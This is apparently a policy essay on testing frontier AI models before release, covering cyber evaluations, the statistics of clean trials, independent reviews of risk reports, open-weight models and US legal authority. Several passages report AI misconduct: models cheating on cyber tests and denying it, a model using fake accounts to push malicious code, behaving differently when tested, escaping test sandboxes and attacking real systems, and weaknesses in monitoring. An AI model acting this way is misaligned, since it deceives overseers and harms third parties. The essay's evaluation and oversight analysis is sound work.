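Even a well-funded, independent body would need tests good enough to decide whether a developer may release a model. Current tests can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear success is enough. A pass is supposed to mean that the model lacks such abilities, but the tests are much worse at showing that.

### What government testers have found

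One of the most detailed public examples is a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to offer for download by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested its hacking skills and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model tries to turn each vulnerability into an attack. An early stage is crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses, which gives them control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent for overall progress, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. But Kimi K3 never reached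 the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven.

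These results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best American models, but they are less useful for deciding whether it was safe to release. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once given initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built with a path for the attacker, so the test may exaggerate the danger to a real company. The test was also small. With one success in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

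The testers switched off the American models' safeguards but left Kimi K3's on, and Kimi K3 still attempted the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model with its safeguards on.

Rankings like this go out of date quickly. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, November 2025's Kimi K2 Thinking, and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, another Chinese model. Eight months later, Moonshot had a model that could sometimes complete an attack on a whole simulated network.

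Test scores can also be too high. In July, UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating during cyber tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when questioned. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may look like a better hacker than it is, so a pass-or-fail rule could block it for an ability it does not have.

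Even an accurate score does not determine how a model should be released. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber level, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

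### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because testers have to draw it out with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that some models scored higher on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs, with larger budgets for computing and data. The British and American testers stopped each of Kimi K3's network attacks at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but an attacker with more money could let an attack run longer.

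Tests also saturate, meaning that models do so well that the results no longer show how capable they are. In June the testing organisation METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR tried and failed the same month to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software without help. Hassabis's plan to revise the tests every quarter would help only if testers could write harder ones that fast.

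A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. During a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Hassabis's secret tests would not stop a model from noticing that its surroundings are artificial.

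When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably was not, though it also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The method therefore works only if both the model's written reasoning and the developer's answers are honest.

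Tests before launch also cannot establish that a safeguard will keep working, because conditions can change after release. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, despite the long tests beforehand. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

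Searches of past records, like tests, can miss dangerous behavior. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests, and found three. In August it found a fourth in transcripts it had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. The larger search gives much better evidence than the first, but few outside testers could do the same, because they rarely have the records.

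### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers ask a model for dangerous help 300 times and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is 1 per cent and each trial is independent, the chance of this happening is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but they cannot rule out a rate just below that. If people made a million such requests, the model could give dangerous help up to about 10,000 times.

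A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence | Failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, even zero. Most people who got a dangerous answer would also lack the skill or the wish to use it. But if the answer explained how to make a contagious virus, one person with both could cause serious harm.

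The calculation also assumes that the testers' requests resemble those people will make later. Attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works. If an attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, the failure rate among those who copy it could approach 100 per cent, regardless of the results of the 300 trials.

Developers can run far more than 300 trials when each is a short conversation. In June OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its release, using about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the method could estimate how often a behaviour would occur if it appeared in at least one in about 200,000 messages, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A behaviour that occurred once in 400,000 messages would be too rare for this method, but would still occur about 2,500 times in a billion messages.

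Long tasks take much more compute to repeat than short ones. At 100 million tokens each, 300 attempts on the simulated company network could use 30 billion tokens. A testing body could run that many occasionally, but probably not for every new version of every model.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Because no single test is conclusive, developers and outside experts also make overall judgements from many kinds of evidence. In a 186-page *Risk Report* published in August, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low as of July. It had called the risk "very low" in its previous report.

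METR assessed that judgement in October, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

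The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the conclusion that the risk was low, but they removed one reason for believing it. Without strong monitoring, that conclusion depends more on the models' limited capabilities, so it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

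In November METR published a second review, this time of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is a serious problem for a pass-or-fail rule, because METR could not say with confidence whether the models had crossed the threshold, even though it had seen extensive private data and had far more information than most testers get.

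### Models in use before release

A second incident at OpenAI supports Amodei's point that a test just before release can come too late. In September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about a week and a half because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This happened without a release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

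The Hugging Face attack in July had been more serious. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it, if they release it at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2", which in July was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In January 2025, METR published a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company's staff could misuse an unreleased model, a foreign state could steal it, or the model could act against its instructions.

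Pre-release tests still make sense for misuse by the public, since most terrorists and criminals can't use a model until its developer releases it. They are poorly suited to theft and loss of control, which can happen before release. Zuckerberg's early checkpoints and Amodei's embedded evaluators would both let outsiders examine models sooner.

Testing earlier has its own dangers. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards. A standards body that ran tests like these would need to contain the models at least as well as developers do.

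### Access to models and findings

The terms on which developers let outsiders examine their models vary a lot, even when the tester and the company are the same. In September, METR examined Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without payment and had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before both published it.

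Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of the risk report or remove any passage from it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But in a November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence mattered, but readers could not check that evidence.

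Secrecy causes a different problem in government testing. The June executive order sets up classified cyber tests and makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible both for the standard and for deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Their assessment would take extra time but would allow an independent check without publishing the tests.

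There are good reasons for some secrecy. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

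A full test report could have helped attackers exploit these weaknesses before everyone else had responded. This is a problem for OpenAI's June plan to have the findings of government tests published. But some findings of this kind don't have to be secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

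The Council on Foreign Relations specialists want the body to settle its secrecy rules before it has sensitive findings, because they fear that officials would otherwise classify more and more. They propose three levels of disclosure: the public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of the most dangerous abilities would be classified. The government would not write the tests, but a small group with security clearances could use intelligence about real threats to improve them.

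Under this arrangement, the public might learn that a model had exceeded a cyber limit without learning how it broke a cipher. The classified level would be less effective when a developer makes the discovery itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, because the company already has the details. A rating can also reveal useful information, just as rival researchers learned from the December announcement that there were weaknesses to find.

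A public rating could also look better than the secret evidence justifies, as Anthropic's monitoring did in the *Risk Report*. The body's independent testers would therefore need the right, which METR has, to say when missing evidence affected their conclusions. They would also need good security, because a body with early access to every developer's models would be a far more attractive target than METR. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys this year, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

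### Certifying the process instead of the model

A test result applies only to one version of a model under particular conditions, so the Council on Foreign Relations specialists would instead certify developers' processes and their continuous monitoring. They would also say openly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. An inspector could check how a company limits internal access, looks for misuse and responds to warnings. Such checks would cover models before release and might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier sooner.

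But monitoring can fail too. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had reported similar results at Anthropic in March. These findings are a good reason to hold regular inspections and not to treat a certificate as proof of safety.

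It is also unclear what the inspectors would certify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedure without knowing whether the procedure worked.

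A certified developer could still build a model that helps a novice make a virus, and monitoring after release might detect the danger only once someone had asked for that help. To stop the release, officials would need evidence about the model itself.

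## Which models would be covered, including Chinese and open-weight ones

A law on pre-release testing also has to say which models need testing. The proposals base this on the amount of computation used to train a model, its benchmark scores, or the size of the company behind it. Each approach could have missed important models in 2026. Open-weight models are the hardest to cover, and many of the best ones come from China.

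### Training computation

Thomas would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level he says only a handful of models on the market reach. Google and ARI start from the same number. Developers can work out the figure before training, so they know early whether the rules will apply.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating how much computation went into training a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then multiply the result by six. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, but large models often use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 used 100 billion and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25 operations,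 less than a fifth of Thomas's threshold. If it used all 2.8 trillion on the same number of tokens, the total would be about 5 × 10^26, five times the threshold. A regulator would need reliable figures from Moonshot to know whether the model exceeded the threshold.

The threshold would also miss some American models. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

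A threshold of 10^26 applied model by model would therefore have exempted some of the year's most capable systems. Thomas's version applies to companies, so one model above the threshold would be enough to cover Anthropic. But a rival that matched those Claude models without ever crossing the threshold would be exempt. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate companies "plainly structured to evade the rules", but that description would not fit a company that stayed below the threshold by training its models efficiently.

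A threshold of 10^25, the figure in both the European Union's AI Act and Anthropic's framework, would cover more models. The research group Epoch AI warns that regulators who use such thresholds will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lower the threshold if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, so a single threshold cannot both keep the number of models small and cover all the dangerous ones.

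### Company size

Anthropic would keep the list of covered models short by including only those from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. Amazon, which released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, would easily meet that condition.

But a dangerous model may cost far less than $1 billion. To estimate training costs, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's H800 chips cost $1.50 to $3 an hour and run at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during pretraining. On those assumptions, 10^25 operations cost roughly $12 million to $56 million. Salaries and failed experiments add a lot to the bill, but a company could still cross Anthropic's computing threshold while spending well under $1 billion a year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less computation in future, so it suggests a threshold based on capabilities.

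Thomas would rather include start-ups that train frontier models, because the members of his self-regulatory body would elect part of its board. He thinks the cost of taking part would be small compared with that of computing.

### Benchmark scores

Hassabis would use a set of benchmarks to measure models' abilities directly. Which models counted as frontier models would depend heavily on the benchmarks the standards body chose. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks but was well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, so it might qualify on a general test but not on a cyber test.

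Hassabis also wants the body to update its thresholds as models improve. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It was similar at cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If the thresholds had risen with the best models, GLM-5.2 could have gone untested even though it matched models that had been near the frontier a few months earlier.

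Ergo might escape coverage in the same way. It passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A moving threshold is sensible for identifying the leading developers, but a model that can help someone make a virus is no less dangerous when a newer model can help more. The body would therefore also need fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities, and should relax them only when defences have improved.

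The other plans give less detail about coverage. OpenAI's June paper is far more detailed on overriding state laws than on its thresholds, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The administration had still not published its testing framework in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

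### Perplexity

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another yardstick. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining.

Testers calculate perplexity by giving the model text that was not in its training data and recording the probability it assigned to each token that came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the "loss", then raise *e* to that average to get perplexity. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor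 would score 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers could use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman's "evolving" limits would then be defined numerically.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Many saturated benchmarks might not show this acceleration.

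Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved their abilities while barely changing loss. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would assign zero probability to words containing Z. They expect subtler tricks in practice and want competent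 outside auditors to look for them.

Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for closed models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

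Pachocki proposed using perplexity to pace development, but the first two objections to that idea also apply to using it to decide which models need testing. A perplexity threshold would have treated GPT-4o and o3 alike, and a developer that wanted to avoid the tests would have a reason to cheat. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of capability than training computation. In a testing law, loss may be most useful as a warning that a developer's next model needs a closer look, with the final decision based on tests of dangerous abilities.

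### Why open-weight models are harder to control

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled or could cut off. Moonshot lost that option with Kimi K3 when it published the model's parameters on 27 July. The British and American testers had released their findings four days earlier, which left just enough time for a warning. Nobody could have recalled the downloaded copies if the testers had found something worse in August.

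Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and further training can undo the model's own refusals. Testers therefore need to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards. Some Chinese models have few safeguards to begin with. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it for help with hacking and running online scams, while comparable American models refused almost every such request.

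A US regulator's power to act before a model's release would depend on the developer. It could fine Amazon or make it delay Ergo. It might need help from European authorities to act against Mistral, the French company that released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Moonshot, a Chinese company, could ignore an American fine if it had no business in the United States. The Rundown AI reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Ergo on two coding tests.

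The administration's voluntary framework does little about Chinese or open-weight models. A source told Axios that it relies on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". The framework also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Duties for hosts and a registry of cleared models

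Because US regulators may be unable to enforce rules against a foreign developer, Thomas would regulate the American companies that offer its models. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a closed foreign model could provide access only after the self-regulatory body had certified the version they used. Foreign developers would have no votes or board seats in that body. Thomas points out that Congress would never let a Chinese company test Mythos's hacking abilities.

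The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models, and companies could deploy only the open-weight models on it. The public would pay for the first test of each model, so that companies using the same one, such as Kimi K3, would not each have to repeat it. If the model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for the retest. Anyone deploying a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained it in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

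That declaration could be a burden for careful companies. Thomson Reuters uses a "substantially retrained" version of Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Retraining can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so an honest company might need to run its own safety tests before signing.

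The registry would also delay deployment. GLM-5.2 had been out for 22 days when CAISI finished assessing it. With the registry in place, American companies would have had to wait at least that long to deploy it, and they would have to wait again for each new version. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a robust CAISI that regularly evaluated Chinese models would cost $60 million a year, which is six times the office's 2025 budget but small compared with what companies spend on AI.

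Hosts may do little testing unless they are required to. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, according to the same article. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to evaluate them.

A rule for hosts might give regulators some indirect influence over Moonshot. Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. An American host could ask for the technical information a tester needed when negotiating that agreement, though Moonshot might refuse.

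Thomas accepts that determined users will still get foreign models, but he thinks the rules would work better for business use, which accounts for most of the volume and "much of the risk". Such rules could reasonably address the danger of a Chinese model introducing flaws into a bank's software. They would do little to prevent an attack with biological weapons, because someone planning one could run a downloaded copy in private. To address that danger, an open-weight model has to pass its tests before release.

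### Recognising other countries' tests

Google's long-term solution, which Thomas supports, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Mistral could then release a model in the United States without repeating the tests it had passed in Europe. But governments would have to trust each other's testers and agree on what counts as a pass.

Trust would be the main obstacle with China. Chinese developers must already submit models to the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering them to the public, but *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes that review as a check on information content. Approval would therefore not be evidence that a model was safe on cyber or biological risks.

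Kahn thinks a strict US standard might spread without formal agreements, because many countries' drug regulators already rely on US Food and Drug Administration decisions. But he also notes that a rule about access to the US market would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own use.

### The ban the administration considered

Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models without waiting for a testing system. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

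Kimi K3 revived the idea. Over the summer Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick debated how far to intervene, with options including sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times report. But a ban was still under consideration on 28 August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

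Liang (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the opposition and argued that US companies should remain free to use Chinese open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because they let more companies run their own AI, which increases demand for its chips. But 179 companies signed a letter against restrictions, with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joining later, according to *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones, but it also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones.

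The opponents' main argument is about competition. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A ban on Chinese models would raise costs for many American companies, because the models are cheap and popular. AsiaOne reports that the three most used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion. The model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

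That episode also suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, was already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face could run Z.ai's model on its own computers. A ban on hosting would affect large companies, which have legal and commercial reasons to comply, more than it would affect criminals. A ban based on the developer's nationality also would not cover an equally dangerous open-weight model from Amazon or Mistral.

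By late November US officials had still not restricted any Chinese developer's models. They were considering a milder plan that would make companies like Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Customers would not learn from this whether the models were safe, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that such labels mean little without robust public evaluations.

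## Which powers need an act of Congress, and why it has not acted

Congress would have to pass a new law to create a registry that American companies must obey, impose a levy on computing or fine companies for skipping a test. A president can arrange a good deal of testing without a new law, but mostly with developers that agree to it. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory oversight of frontier models since 2023, but Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

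### What a president can do alone

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure military supplies, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies that act under such an agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Thomas thinks a president could use the act to set up a "proto-SRO". Developers would draft testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them.

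No company would have to sign an agreement, though. A purchasing rule matters much more to a company that wants Pentagon contracts than to one that earns most of its money from advertising. The next president could also end the arrangement.

Export controls carry penalties, but Congress designed them to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals. Fable 5 became unavailable to Americans in June only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might have kept serving Americans, and the same export-control order would then have done little to prevent dangerous use by Americans.

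The president needs Congress for most of the other powers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a wartime strike, because no statute allowed it. By that reasoning, a president probably could not order every frontier developer to join a private body and obey its rules. A lasting antitrust exemption also needs a statute. The Justice Department can promise not to sue developers that coordinate on safety, but a state or a smaller rival could still sue them.

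Only Congress can authorise a compulsory levy. Thomas's version would probably survive a legal challenge, because it has safeguards similar to those in a scheme the Supreme Court upheld in 2025. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise rural and low-income service, although a private company helps to calculate them. The statute limited how much the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could raise, and the commission kept the final decision.

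### Why a private body cannot have the last word

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help write binding rules but may not make them without government approval. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. The justices objected to giving companies power over their competitors, and Aidan Gomez makes the same complaint about the leading AI developers.

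The most useful recent cases on giving regulatory power to a private body concern horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not rewrite the rules itself. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this left the private body in charge. Congress amended the law a month later to let the FTC change the rules, and another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld the new version.

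In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the horseracing authority's amended rule-making arrangement but rejected its enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate, search and penalise people in racing and the FTC could usually step in only afterwards. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of FCC v. Consumers' Research, its ruling on telephone subsidies.

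FINRA has had similar trouble. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might go out of business while waiting for that review.

An order that stops a model's release has nearly the same effect as an expulsion, because models become outdated so quickly. In the safest design, the private body would run the tests and recommend a halt, and the supervising agency would sign the order. If testers found a serious danger, for example, the agency might have five days to agree or let the release go ahead. This design would again involve a government official in the most contentious decisions.

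The doctrine also makes an SRO slower than its supporters expect. Thomas accepts that the agency must approve every new rule. He would let the agency demand a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's was inadequate. He would also limit the subjects on which officials could edit rules, make them give reasons, and let courts settle disputes, so that officials don't take over the drafting.

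### Which agency would supervise

Until recently, supporters of strong oversight could have asked for an independent agency, with leaders who served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without giving either reason, and the Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another. A commission may still be harder to misuse than an agency run by a single secretary, because its members have to vote, but the president can now replace members whose votes he opposes.

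Thomas instead relies on the SRO's private board for independence, but the horse racing cases limit how much independence the board can provide. The president could still dismiss the officials who approve the board's rules, and the courts may require that those officials have the power to rewrite the rules.

Despite its long experience with SROs, the SEC would need new legal authority to oversee one for AI developers, just as any other agency would. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it supervise stock exchanges, clearing agencies and associations of securities dealers, and a company that trains AI models is none of these.

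Thomas doubts that the SEC has the expertise, and he objects to the other candidates too. He says the FTC and the FCC have a history of political controversy, Treasury is far from the technical work, and Energy has no regulatory culture. He adds that committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome, and that a new agency would offer a clean start but could take years to set up. He is too harsh on Energy, since its laboratories already have the scientists and the clearances for nuclear testing.

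He would keep the supervising agency at the Commerce Department but separate CAISI's testing of unreleased models from NIST, which is not a regulator. CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information, Kahn reports, and in May the intelligence agencies competed with Commerce for control of testing. Commerce also promotes American industry, and its secretary signed the June letters. Moving CAISI out of NIST would not change who gives the orders, so a statute would have to set the grounds for an order and send disputes to court.

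### From licensing to evaluation, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, and be able to withdraw the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. That September, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework calling for an independent body to license and audit developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. They did not turn the whole framework into a bill.

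A bill introduced in Congress in December 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended. By May 2025, Altman had changed his mind, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

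Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to supply what the department asked for, but the bill set no pass mark, and a bad result would not by itself stop a release. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress. This approach was sensible given how immature the tests were, and it resembles what OpenAI proposed nine months later, but Congress did not pass the bill.

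### The bills of 2026

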